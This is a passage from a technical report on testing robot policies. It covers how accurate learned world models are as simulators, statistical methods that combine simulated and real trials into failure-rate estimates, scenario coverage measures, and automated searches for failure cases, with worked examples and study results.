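| Direction of a change in success predicted correctly | 26 to 76% | 95 to 100% |

To compare reasons for failure, experts watched each failed rollout and labelled it as a failure of planning, such as choosing the wrong object, or of execution, such as dropping the right one. Suppose a policy fails through planning in 10 percent of simulated rollouts and through execution in 40 percent, but in the world model those rates are 35 and 15 percent. The total failure rate is 50 percent in both, but the world model's rate for each type is off by 25 points.

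On the physical G1, the error was smaller, at 9.2 to 23.6 points depending on the world model. If chance variation there is similar to RoboTwin's 6.1 points, the best models' errors were close to the smallest that 50 rollouts per policy and task can measure. But the robot performed only two tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes.

The stage test divides a task into steps and records the step where each rollout first fails beyond recovery. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 percent of RoboTwin rollouts and failed to place a block in 16 percent. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 percent, so a developer relying on it would focus on the wrong step.

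For the boundary test, the researchers moved, turned or resized one object in small steps until success changed by at least 30 percentage points between neighboring conditions. They settled on 60 such pairs of conditions in RoboTwin, measured the simulator's success rates again, and ran each world model ten times under each condition. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Of the seven world models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

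Across all seven models, 400 of 420 predictions (95.2 percent) understated the change in success. This figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers selected pairs with large changes, and no prediction can overstate a drop from 100 percent to zero. The predictions also aren't independent, since they share the same 60 pairs. These limitations don't explain the errors in direction as easily. Many of the models predicted direction no better than chance. On LIBERO, no model predicted the direction correctly in more than 17.5 percent of cases for any type of change, partly because some models showed the policy failing under both conditions.

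### Invented successes

Some world models also show a robot succeeding when it should have failed. For example, the gripper closes beside the object, but the object still rises with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data that consists mostly of successful demonstrations. In those recordings, an object near a closing gripper almost always ends up in it, and a grasp that misses by a centimetre looks very similar on camera to one that succeeds. The audited simulators for ANYmal D had a related problem, because their training recording contained no falls.

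A simple formula shows how this distorts a success rate:

P = kR + f(1 − R)

R is the real success rate and P is the success rate in the world model. The model preserves a share k of the real successes and turns a share f of the real failures into successes. If k and f are the same for every policy, the points (R, P) lie on a straight line and the correlation is perfect, even if f is large.

ProWorld's developers added failed grasps to its training data. They took successful grasps in a physics simulator, replayed them with the arm shifted sideways, and let the simulated physics determine the outcome. They kept the replays in which the object barely rose. These replays made up 10 percent of the data used in the final adaptation to the test robot. The world model therefore still depended on a physics simulator for much of its evidence about missed grasps.

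Wang and colleagues tested the result on 12 combinations of policy and task, using 200 real rollouts. Before the change, the fitted line was P = 0.76R + 18.41, in percent. By the formula above, about 18 percent of failures became successes. With the failure data, the line was P = 0.82R + 10.53, which lowers that share to about 11 percent. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so a developer who looked only at correlation would have missed most of the improvement. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each combination had only about 17 real rollouts.

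*DreamTrue* instead trains a world model without recordings of failures. People labelled visible faults in a large collection of generated videos, such as an object rising without being held, and a second network learned to detect them. The developers then altered the end points of recorded arm movements, had the world model generate the outcomes, and trained it to produce videos that the second network rated as less faulty. In a test with 160 altered movements, human reviewers found faulty interactions in 77 videos before this training and in 10 afterwards. Another world model, GE-Sim 2.0, had 12 without this training, so the training isn't the only way to reach a low rate.

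The developers also checked success rates on three RoboTwin tasks, using movements that four policies had already produced. The average error was 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline. This was an easier test than a closed loop because the policies never had to react to the generated images. The method also rewards videos that look plausible, even when they are wrong. For example, if the gripper hides the object, a video can show a convincing lift that would not have happened.

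### Errors by the automatic judge

Judging thousands of videos by hand would use up much of the time saved, so RoboWorld uses a language model, GPT-4o, to score each rollout from 0 to 5 based on one frame per second. On about 100 rollouts that people also scored, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher than theirs. In some cases it described a task as complete although the scene had hardly changed.

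Even so, the policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. Leniency does little harm to a ranking if every policy benefits about equally. The scoring rules also help, because a rollout earns 3 out of 5 points if the video breaks down just as the robot touches the right object. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. But a score that includes this partial credit can't be converted into a success rate.

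Zhang and colleagues were more cautious, having two AI models judge every video and an expert settle the cases where the models disagreed. The models agreed on 90.1 percent of the videos, but when people checked a sample of these, they reached a different verdict in 3 percent. An error rate of 3 percent matters little for a policy that fails half the time, but for one that fails in 1 percent of rollouts, the errors could conceal most of the real failures or account for most of the reported ones.

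### Which uses does the evidence support?

The developers reported correlations of 0.95 and 0.989, while the best model in WorldFailBench reached only 0.60 for success rates. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging. Jeon and colleagues gave each policy one overall score from hundreds of rollouts in varied scenes, so errors on individual tasks could cancel out. Agreement improved as they added rollouts. Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation for each task and averaged the results. ProWorld's 0.95 pools results across tasks and policies, so part of it may reflect that some tasks are harder than others.

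Developers also tend to report good results for their own world models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.33 for a competing model, Ctrl-World, on the same 12 combinations, and its correlation in WorldFailBench was 0.17.

The evidence therefore supports using a world model to choose which versions of a policy to try on the robot, if the test covers many tasks and someone has checked that particular world model against real trials. It also supports searching edited scenes for possible hazards, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary physical check. It doesn't support using a world model to decide which part of a policy needs work or to estimate how far an object can move before the policy fails. A generated video without an accident also doesn't show that a scene is safe.

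A physics simulator is also easier to correct when its results are wrong. An engineer who finds that the simulated bin in SO-101 Bench is too heavy can enter the correct mass and run the test again. The world models described here have no setting for mass, so the engineer would have to collect more recordings, retrain the network and check whether the error was gone.

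## How are simulated and real trials combined into a failure rate?

Engineers can run many trials in simulation, repeat some of them on the robot, and use the differences to correct the simulated average. They still need most of the real trials they would run without simulation. In the main published test on a physical arm, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent for two policies, but gave no reduction when simulated and real outcomes were unrelated.

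### Real trials alone

Suppose a robot lifts 50 food containers without dropping one. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. If it fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

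The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 50 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, the bound is 5.8 percent, and after 300 it is 1 percent. Showing that a robot fails in fewer than one task in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or three weeks of continuous running at one trial a minute. If the robot fails once, it takes about 47,000 trials.

A robot that barely meets the target, failing once in 10,000 tasks on average, has a 5 percent chance of passing this test, which requires 30,000 tasks without a failure. A robot ten times as reliable has a 74 percent chance.

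A small test leaves a wide range of plausible failure rates even when failures are common. The best system in SO-101 Bench failed in 16 of 45 real rollouts, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 23 to 50 percent.

### Correcting a simulated average

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots under the name SureSim. The simulated outcome serves as the prediction and the real outcome as the measurement. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

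(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term averages the outcomes f of N simulated trials. The second averages the difference between the real outcome y and the simulated outcome f over n paired trials.

Suppose the container policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated lifts. Engineers then run another 50 lifts both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulated robot succeeds in 44 and the real one in 34, and the real robot never succeeds where the simulated one fails. The real success rate on these 50 lifts is 20 points lower than the simulated rate, so the estimated overall success rate is 90 − 20 = 70 percent and the failure rate is 30 percent. The 50 real lifts alone would have given a failure rate of 32 percent.

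The correction removes the simulator's bias, however large. If the 1,000 lifts and the 50 pairs come from the same mix of containers and positions, the simulated terms cancel on average and leave the real rate. A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise, because its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Running more simulations shrinks only the first part. In the example, the variance of y − f is 0.16, compared with 0.218 for the real outcomes alone. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points instead of 6.6, about what 66 real trials would have given, so the simulation saved about 16 real trials. Another million simulated lifts would reduce the standard error by less than a tenth of a point.

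### SureSim on a physical arm

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added more than 2,100 objects from an existing simulation library. They scored each rollout from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

Researchers took a policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and tested how well it handled other objects. For each object, they separately averaged the results of five real rollouts and 100 simulated ones. The real and simulated averages had a correlation of 0.72. Combining results from 60 objects tested both ways with results from 700 tested only in simulation reduced the width of the 90 percent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimated that this cut the number of hardware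 trials needed by more than 25 percent.

The other policy was π0, a general-purpose policy that the team had fine-tuned on seven objects. Across four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20 percent. When the team left out the position where π0 did worst, the correlation fell to −0.05 and no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. That position was also hard in simulation, so it probably accounted for much of the earlier correlation. Among the easier positions, simulated results didn't indicate which objects the real robot would fail to handle.

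The guarantee on SureSim's intervals holds for any number of trials, whereas the standard errors above are approximations for large samples. But the guarantee requires all the trials to come from the same mix of conditions, and the experiment met this requirement only roughly. The extra simulated objects came from the library, though the team removed those with no counterpart among the real ones. If the remaining library objects are 3 points easier in simulation than the real collection, the estimate is 3 points too high, and the paired trials can't reveal the error. The researchers explain that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

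The reported savings also apply to an average score rather than a failure rate. An average of 0.9 could mean that one rollout in ten fails completely, or that four in ten end with a bad release scored at 0.75. The method works equally well when each rollout is scored only as a success or failure, but someone has to decide what counts as failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also calibrates simulated estimates with a few paired rollouts, notes that benchmarks often report grasping success above 95 percent. When the simulated robot had to grasp the correct part of the object, the best policy succeeded in 80 percent of trials.

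### Why the saving is modest

The correction above gives the simulation full weight. A smaller weight λ is often better. With unlimited simulation, the weighted estimate is

ȳ − λ(f̄ − F)

where ȳ and f̄ are the real and simulated averages over the paired trials, and F is the simulated average over all conditions. If f̄ is above F, the paired trials probably happened to be easy ones, so the formula lowers the estimate. Its variance is

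(σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

Here σ_y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between paired outcomes. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_y/σ_f, where it equals σ_y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Engineers therefore need only 1 − ρ² times as many real trials to reach the same variance as real trials alone. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9 percent of the real trials, 0.5 saves 25 percent, 0.71 saves half, and 0.9 saves 81 percent.

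Hickok published enough counts to work out this correlation for the 45 paired layouts in SO-101 Bench. The last two columns are calculated here from his counts.

| System | Both succeed | Only simulation | Only robot | Neither | ρ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 28 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 19 | 11 | 5 | 10 | 0.28 | 8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 8 | 17 | 3 | 17 | 0.20 | 4% |
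| π0.5 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 22 | 0.36 | 13% |
| MolmoAct2 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 0.75 | 57% |
| All pairs pooled | 69 | 57 | 10 | 89 | 0.46 | 22% |

The pooled correlation is partly due to some systems being better than others in both settings. Those differences don't help someone testing a single policy, so the rows for single systems are more relevant, although 45 pairs give only a rough estimate for each.

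These savings also assume the best weight, which is about 0.45 for the pooled data. At full weight, the variance of y − f is 0.254, compared with 0.228 for the real outcomes alone, so engineers would need about 12 percent more real trials than if they ignored the simulation. They normally have to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which is also risky. When Badithela and colleagues tried control variates, a method of this kind, the intervals appeared to miss the true value more often as they added simulations.

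The formula needs the correlation between single paired outcomes. The correlation of 0.90 is between the five systems' overall success rates, and each of those averages 45 rollouts, which removes most of the luck in single attempts. It would therefore be a mistake to put 0.90 into the formula and expect to save 81 percent.

Random variation in outcomes limits the saving in real trials even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time from half of the starting positions and 50 percent of the time from the other half, and the simulator reproduces these chances exactly. Pairing one simulated rollout with each real one gives a correlation of 0.19 and saves less than 4 percent of the real trials. Averaging many simulated rollouts from each starting position raises the correlation to 0.44 and the saving to 19 percent. SureSim similarly averaged 20 simulated rollouts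 from slightly different positions for each real starting position.

### Using simulation as a first guess

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, describe a method that needs no paired trials. It uses a bank of simulators, each of which predicts an average score and a variance. Before each real trial, the software combines the predictions into one average, m, and one variance, v. It then places an imaginary bet that the next real result will be on the same side of the current estimate τ as m is. The size of the bet is

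b = λ|m − τ| / v, up to a maximum of 1

where λ now sets how cautious the betting is. After the trial, the software gives more influence to the simulators that predicted the result well. It then recalculates τ as an average of all the real results so far, each weighted by its bet.

The bets also produce an imaginary wealth, which starts at 1 and grows when they win. If the bets have no real advantage, this wealth has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, so a large gain is evidence that the simulators contain useful information. Mahboob and colleagues caution that the gain doesn't give the probability that their estimate is better than a plain average.

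They attribute the method's advantage to giving more weight to less variable results. This is doubtful for independent trials under constant conditions, because every result then has the same variance before it is observed, so equal weights are best. The formula for the bet suggests another explanation. When τ is close to m, the bet is close to zero, so new results hardly move the estimate. In effect, the method keeps the estimate near the simulators' prediction, which helps only if that prediction is good.

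The physical test fits this explanation. A low-cost arm moved a bucket to a target 102 millimetres away, and the researchers measured how far it missed by. They used 119 trials to establish the true average error, then checked how well the method estimated it from 30 trials at a time. The banks contained simple probability distributions with no model of the arm. Most banks gave more accurate estimates than the plain average, especially in later trials, but a deliberately skewed one did not. The evidence is limited because the 90 test runs were overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials.

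Mahboob and colleagues also compared their betting method with their own version of SureSim on a walking task, using one simulator in place of the real robot. With 30 "real" trials and 20 extra simulated ones, SureSim was less accurate than a plain average. With 3,200 extra simulations, it was about as accurate as the betting method. But SureSim provides a confidence interval, while the betting method gives only a single estimate. That is a serious limitation for a safety decision, because an estimated failure rate of 1 percent could have an upper bound of 2 percent or 10 percent.

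Simulation can also help decide which real trials to run. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ranking policies while keeping the chance of any wrong ordering below a chosen limit, such as 10 percent. A standard way to do this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit equally among all pairs of policies. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so each pair gets less than half a percent and needs many trials. AnyRank uses simulated results to give larger shares to the pairs that look easiest to separate. Once real trials have settled a pair, its share goes to the pairs still undecided.

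AnyRank's ranking is determined only by real results, so a bad simulation can't invalidate it. In one test, a world model's predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with real performance among six of the seven policies, but AnyRank's guarantee still held and it needed about as many trials as without the predictions. In a towel-folding test with a correlation of 0.89, simulation reduced the number of real trials from 204 to 195. The paper's headline reduction in trials of up to 50 percent comes from passing on the shares, and AnyRank achieves about the same reduction without simulation. AnyRank doesn't estimate a failure rate, so its top-ranked policy could still fail too often to use.

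### Rare failures

Paired trials are least helpful when failures are rare. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated failure rate plus the share of trials that succeed in simulation but fail in reality. A million simulated trials without a failure would put the simulated rate close to zero, but that share has to be estimated from the pairs. If 300 pairs show no disagreement, it could still be as high as 1 percent, the same bound that 300 real trials without a failure give without any simulation. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 real trials, unless engineers make assumptions about how the simulator errs.

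Importance sampling makes such an assumption. Engineers deliberately test difficult conditions more often than they occur in use, then reduce the weight of the results to compensate. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the robot fails under conditions xᵢ and 0 otherwise, p is how common those conditions are in use, and q is how common they are in the test.

Suppose one container in 1,000 is greasy, and the robot drops half of the greasy ones but never drops a clean one. The failure rate is 0.05 percent, so 1,000 ordinary trials would probably contain no failures. If half of the test containers are greasy instead, each greasy one gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 250 of the 1,000 lifts fail, and the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.05 percent, with a standard error of about 5 percent of that value. It would take roughly 670,000 ordinary trials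 to get an equally precise estimate.

When the trials are simulated, this precision can be misleading. If the simulated robot drops 5 percent of greasy containers but the real one drops 50 percent, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations makes it look more certain without correcting it. The same happens if greasy containers are ten times as common in the workplace as engineers assumed. If thin walls sometimes buckle with the real robot but the simulator treats them as rigid, the estimate leaves out those failures.

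Ordinary paired trials are unlikely to expose these errors. Fifty pairs with containers from the workplace have only a 5 percent chance of including a greasy one, so the simulator could match the robot in all 50 and still be badly wrong about grease. Badithela and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars in their review of earlier work. Importance sampling in simulation gave statistical confidence in a car's safety, but the guarantee can be biased because real driving conditions are hard to model.

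A safer approach is to use the simulator only to choose q and to run the weighted trials on the robot. According to Mahboob and colleagues, this is how roboticists typically use importance sampling. Engineers would give the real arm greasy containers in half of the trials and count how common such containers are in the workplace, which doesn't require a robot. If the simulator is wrong about which conditions are difficult, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as the test includes every condition in which the robot can fail. An unexpected failure can still change the estimate substantially. In the example, a clean container has a weight of about 2, so dropping one would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.05 to 0.25 percent.

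### When the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that the trials represent the conditions of use. Suppose the robot lifts 300 clean containers without a failure, but 10 percent of the containers in the workplace are greasy. The trials put an upper limit of 1 percent on the failure rate for clean containers but no limit on the rate for greasy ones, so the overall rate could be almost 11 percent. In SO-101 Bench, the best system succeeded in 12 of 15 real rollouts with objects from its training set, but in 7 of 15 with unfamiliar kinds of object. Its overall success rate of 64 percent therefore applies only where the mix of objects and tasks resembles the one tested.

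The policy must also stay the same, because retraining produces a new policy and the old trials don't count towards its bound. Counting only the final, successful test is misleading. Suppose a team tests a policy 50 times, retrains it if it fails and repeats this for up to ten rounds. If retraining never helps and the failure rate stays at 5.8 percent, the team has a 40 percent chance of getting a set of 50 trials without a failure. Changes to the hardware can matter as much as retraining, as they did when OpenAI ran its block-turning policy again a year later.

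Finally, the trials must be independent. If 300 lifts consist of ten attempts on each of 30 containers, and every attempt on the same container gives the same result, the engineers really have 30 trials. The upper bound is then 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The SureSim team avoided this error by treating five rollouts with the same object as a single result. Heat and slow changes in the equipment can also make the result of one trial depend on earlier ones. Mahboob and colleagues switched their arm off and on again for every trial and let it cool for at least a minute. Hickok alternated between the learned policies in blocks and checked the camera image before each rollout, so that gradual changes wouldn't favor one policy. These precautions make the trials more independent, but they can also make them less like real use. A robot on an eight-hour shift doesn't get a minute to cool down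 after every lift, so its failure rate late in the shift may be higher than the tests indicate.

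## How are test scenarios chosen, and what does covering them prove?

A failure rate applies only to the conditions tested, so engineers must choose which ones to include. They list everything that can vary in the robot's intended use, then either spread tests across the list or search it for conditions that make the robot fail. High coverage proves only that the robot passed those runs in that simulator. In 2026, one team used a physical rover to rerun tests that had passed in simulation, and almost half failed.

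### Building a scenario space

A mobile manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, might bring parts to a worker at an assembly bench. (The figures for this robot are illustrative.) Engineers might start with a description of its intended use and identify ten parameters that vary: the part, how slippery it is, where the worker stands, which way they face, the floor, the lighting, the sensor delay, the speed of the base, the battery charge and the clutter on the bench. They give each parameter a range, such as 0.1 to 0.4 seconds for the sensor delay. A scenario is one choice of value for every parameter.

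Some combinations are impossible or unrealistic, so the scenario space also needs constraints. The worker can't stand at the bench and in the doorway at once. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which looks for failures in simulated pick-and-place tasks, warns that its sampling method varies mass and size independently, although a larger object of the same material is heavier. Without a constraint linking mass to size, some of the handover robot's test runs would be wasted on bolts as heavy as a gearbox.

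Engineers also need to know how likely each value is, which they can estimate by counting how often it occurs in the workplace. They use these likelihoods to calculate a failure rate and to decide which situations are too rare to test. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) advise caution when ruling out rare situations, because the estimates will be at least slightly wrong. If the safety target is one in a million, a team might leave out a situation only if its estimated probability is one in 100 million or lower.

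### What coverage measures count

Requirement coverage is the share of written requirements that at least one test exercises. If the handover robot's specification has 40 requirements and the tests exercise 36, coverage is 90 percent. This measure can't reveal a missing requirement. Alexander and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that swerves onto snow-covered grass to avoid a crash and slides towards a group of children, because nobody had written a requirement for snow.

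Situation coverage, proposed as a complement to other measures of test coverage, counts the external circumstances a robot has met. In one example, a simulated car drives through junctions where roads can leave in four directions, which gives 15 possible junction shapes. The car can meet four kinds of road user, so there are 15 × 4 = 60 combinations to cover. Covering each shape and each road user separately would reduce this to 19 cases, but could miss a problem that occurs only with trucks at one kind of junction.

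Setting up a situation in simulation doesn't guarantee that it will occur. The simulated worker may start within reach of the arm but never reach for the part while the arm is still moving. Alexander and colleagues therefore generally prefer to count a situation as covered only when it occurs during the run. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) combines situation coverage with this kind of monitoring to test a drone in a mine.

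Counting a box as covered also relies on the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in every scenario in the box. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could cover all 60 boxes without exposing the faults they have in mind, because those faults also depend on speed, timing and direction of approach.

Another measure counts the states that the robot and its surroundings reached. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, applied it to a simulated cell where an arm carries metal parts between a worker's bench and a welder. They replaced the safety cage with a sensor that stops the arm when the worker enters. A safety analysis had identified five events to watch for, such as a collision or an arm moving too fast near a person. They broke these events down into simple conditions and, for each pair of conditions, counted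 how many joint states occurred.

One study ran 1,000 simulations with each of six methods for choosing scenarios. Every method, including random choice, triggered all five events, for 100 percent event coverage. Coverage of pairs of conditions stayed near 55 percent for every method, partly because some pairs were impossible, such as the worker being at the bench and the welder at the same time. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the tester knows what the total includes.

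The runs still exposed collisions between the worker and a motionless arm, which the safety analysis had not linked to any unsafe action. They also showed that the arm could reach outside its cell and hit the worker.

There is little evidence that aiming for situation coverage finds more faults than random testing. In experiments that planted faults in the software of simulated cars, *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* reports a very slight advantage for situation coverage, while *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) reports none. This may be because random testing already finds faults that aren't rare. If a fault shows up in 5 percent of scenarios, 60 random tests have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Systematic coverage helps most when a fault affects only one rare box of situations, because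 random testing needs about 280 runs on average to hit all 60 boxes.

### Combinations of parameters

If each of the handover robot's ten parameters has four levels, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one simulated run every 18 seconds, roughly the speed in Lesage and Alexander's study, testing them all would take about seven months on one computer.

Combinatorial coverage reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from different parameters appear together in at least one test. Ten parameters with four values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test sets all ten parameters, so it covers 45 of these combinations. Covering all 720 therefore takes at least 16 tests, and in practice software can do it with two to three dozen.

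Pairwise tests can miss a fault that needs three particular values at once. Suppose the robot brakes too late only when the floor is oily, the part is heavy and the sensors are slow. Any three parameters have 64 combinations of values, so a set of 28 tests misses at least 36 of them, possibly including the dangerous one. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 64 tests.

Tests that cover every pair can still miss two other types of fault. One occurs between the tested values, for example at a camera angle where the worker's sleeve blends into the bench. The other occurs only some of the time. In 28 tests, each pair of values appears 1.75 times on average. If a certain pair makes the robot drop the part in one run out of ten, the tests have only about a 17 percent chance of revealing the fault.

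Many robot tests don't try to cover pairs of changes. Peng and colleagues built the 1,000 scenarios of the ManiGuard safety tests from 200 household tasks, using each task's original form and four variants that each change one thing, such as an object's location or the wording of the instruction. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a failure, but it can't reveal a failure that occurs only when two things change together.

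### Searching for a failure

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the robot violates a requirement. It starts by turning the requirement into a number that measures how close the robot came to a violation. For a scenario x, the safety margin is

ρ(x) = min over t of [ d(x, t) − d_req(x, t) ]

Here d is the distance between the robot and the worker at time t, and d_req is the required distance at that time. The minimum picks out the worst moment of the run. A positive margin means the robot stayed farther from the worker than required throughout the run, and a negative one means it violated the requirement.

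Suppose the handover robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the worker while its base is moving. The base and the worker approach each other, both at 0.8 metres a second, and are 2 metres apart when the worker comes into view. The base keeps going for a sensor delay of τ seconds, then brakes at *a* metres per second squared until it stops. The two close 1.6τ metres during the delay and 0.96/*a* metres during braking, so the margin over the 0.5-metre limit when the base stops is 1.5 − 1.6τ − 0.96/*a* metres.

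| Run | Sensor delay | Braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.54 m |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.22 m |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.22 m |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 1.0 m/s² | −0.10 m |

After the first run, an optimizer tries a longer delay and then weaker braking. Each lowers the margin, so it combines them in the fourth run, finds a violation and stops. If each run had returned only a pass or fail, the first three would all have passed and given the optimizer no direction. Tests that changed one parameter at a time would have ended after the third run without a failure.

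A learned policy has no such formula, so computing each margin requires a simulated run. The requirement also has to specify safety rather than task completion, because 6 to 21 percent of successful rollouts in ManiGuard's simulations broke a safety rule.

Some hazards need two conditions at once, such as an arm moving too fast while too close to a person. Lesage and Alexander scored each condition from 0 to 1 at every moment and took the lower of the two, so a fast arm far from anyone scores low. The score for the whole run is the highest of these values. In this version the score rises with danger, so the optimizer searches for high scores.

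### Choosing the next scenario

Bayesian optimization suits cases where each simulation is slow and there are only a few parameters. It fits a statistical model to the margins measured so far, which gives a predicted margin μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested scenario. The optimizer might then run the scenario with the lowest μ − κσ, where κ is a number chosen by the engineers. A larger κ makes it try unexplored scenarios more often instead of staying near the worst margins already found.

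This search can find a failure so unlikely that it hardly matters. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues described in 2020, looks for likely failures instead. It uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to choose a disturbance at each moment of the run, such as a burst of sensor noise or a wheel slip. The reward goes up when the robot fails and down when a disturbance is unlikely.

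Suppose the handover robot hits the bench after either one sensor fault, which has a probability of one in a million, or three independent disturbances, which each have a probability of one in 20. The three disturbances together have a probability of one in 8,000, so the search should prioritize that combination. The reliability of this ranking depends on how accurate the probability estimates are.

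Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios, and engineers can use it with any of these methods. A short program might place the worker at random within a metre of the bench, set the probability of a wet floor and keep the worker from overlapping the furniture. Each run produces a different scenario that satisfies the constraints. VerifAI, a companion toolkit, runs the scenarios in a simulator, calculates the margins and chooses the next scenario, for example by random sampling or Bayesian optimization.

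### What searches have found

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures in four vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policies had to pick up one of seven objects in SIMPLER's simulated scenes. The software generated candidate scenes, and a model trained on the results so far predicted which would cause a failure. In one version, the software took the candidates predicted to cause a failure and ran the one that differed most from earlier scenes. Each search had 200 runs, and the researchers repeated it ten times. The table gives the best result for each policy from any of their methods.

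| Policy | Failures in random scenes | Failures in searched scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% |

For GR00T, that is about 131 failures in 200 runs instead of 71. Choosing scenes only for variety, without predicting failures, raised GR00T's failure rate by less than one percentage point over random choice.

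The search found nearly twice as many failures as random testing, but few new kinds. Random testing had already produced GR00T failures with almost 96 percent of the objects. The share of table positions where failures occurred rose only from 78 percent with random testing to 83 percent with the search. Both methods covered about 86 percent of the positions overall, so this coverage figure did not reflect the difference in the number of failures found.

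Kanwal and colleagues tested only in simulation, so their study can't show how many of the failures would occur on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for physical tasks, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the real robot.

### Repeating the failures on hardware

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a small wheeled rover that uses a neural network to steer around a taped track. They searched for small patches of noise in the camera image that would disturb the steering. To save time, they first measured how much each set of patches changed the network's steering on 51 stored images, then ran only the best sets in full simulation. In the median search, 70 percent of these sets made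 the simulated rover leave the track, compared with 54 percent for an unguided search.

The researchers then chose 60 sets of patches, half of which had caused a simulated failure, and ran each once on the physical rover. They had simulated each set twice, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Failed on the rover | Passed on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| Passed in simulation | 28 | 31 |

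Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 (95 percent) also occurred on the rover. But the rover failed in 72 percent of all the comparisons, so even picking sets of patches at random would have been right 72 percent of the time. The 120 comparisons also count every physical run twice, so they provide less evidence than 120 separate runs would.

The simulated passes are more worrying, because 28 of the 59 sets of patches that passed in simulation (47 percent) failed on the rover. The simulation caught 67 percent of the physical failures, but this figure depends on how many sets the researchers chose from each group. If only 10 percent of the sets had failed in simulation and the other rates had stayed the same, it would have caught 18 percent.

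The simulation probably missed some failures because its track was a large oval, while the physical track was U-shaped with tighter turns that left the rover less room to recover. The experiment also covers only one rover, one network and one kind of disturbance.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searched for changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. On a physical arm, shapes found in simulation reduced success from 90 percent to as little as 22.5 percent. Retraining the policy to handle such shapes raised success on the physical versions to as much as 90 percent. These are the most extreme results, so they don't show how often a shape that causes failures in simulation also causes them on the robot.

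Surrealist is a tool that searches for difficult obstacle layouts. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers who work with industrial mobile robots said the failures it found were realistic and recognized them from real robots. One said, "I would still retest" on the physical robot. The engineers also valued building simulated tests from failures that had already happened on a robot, but 37 percent rated the effort as high.

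### False alarms and missed failures

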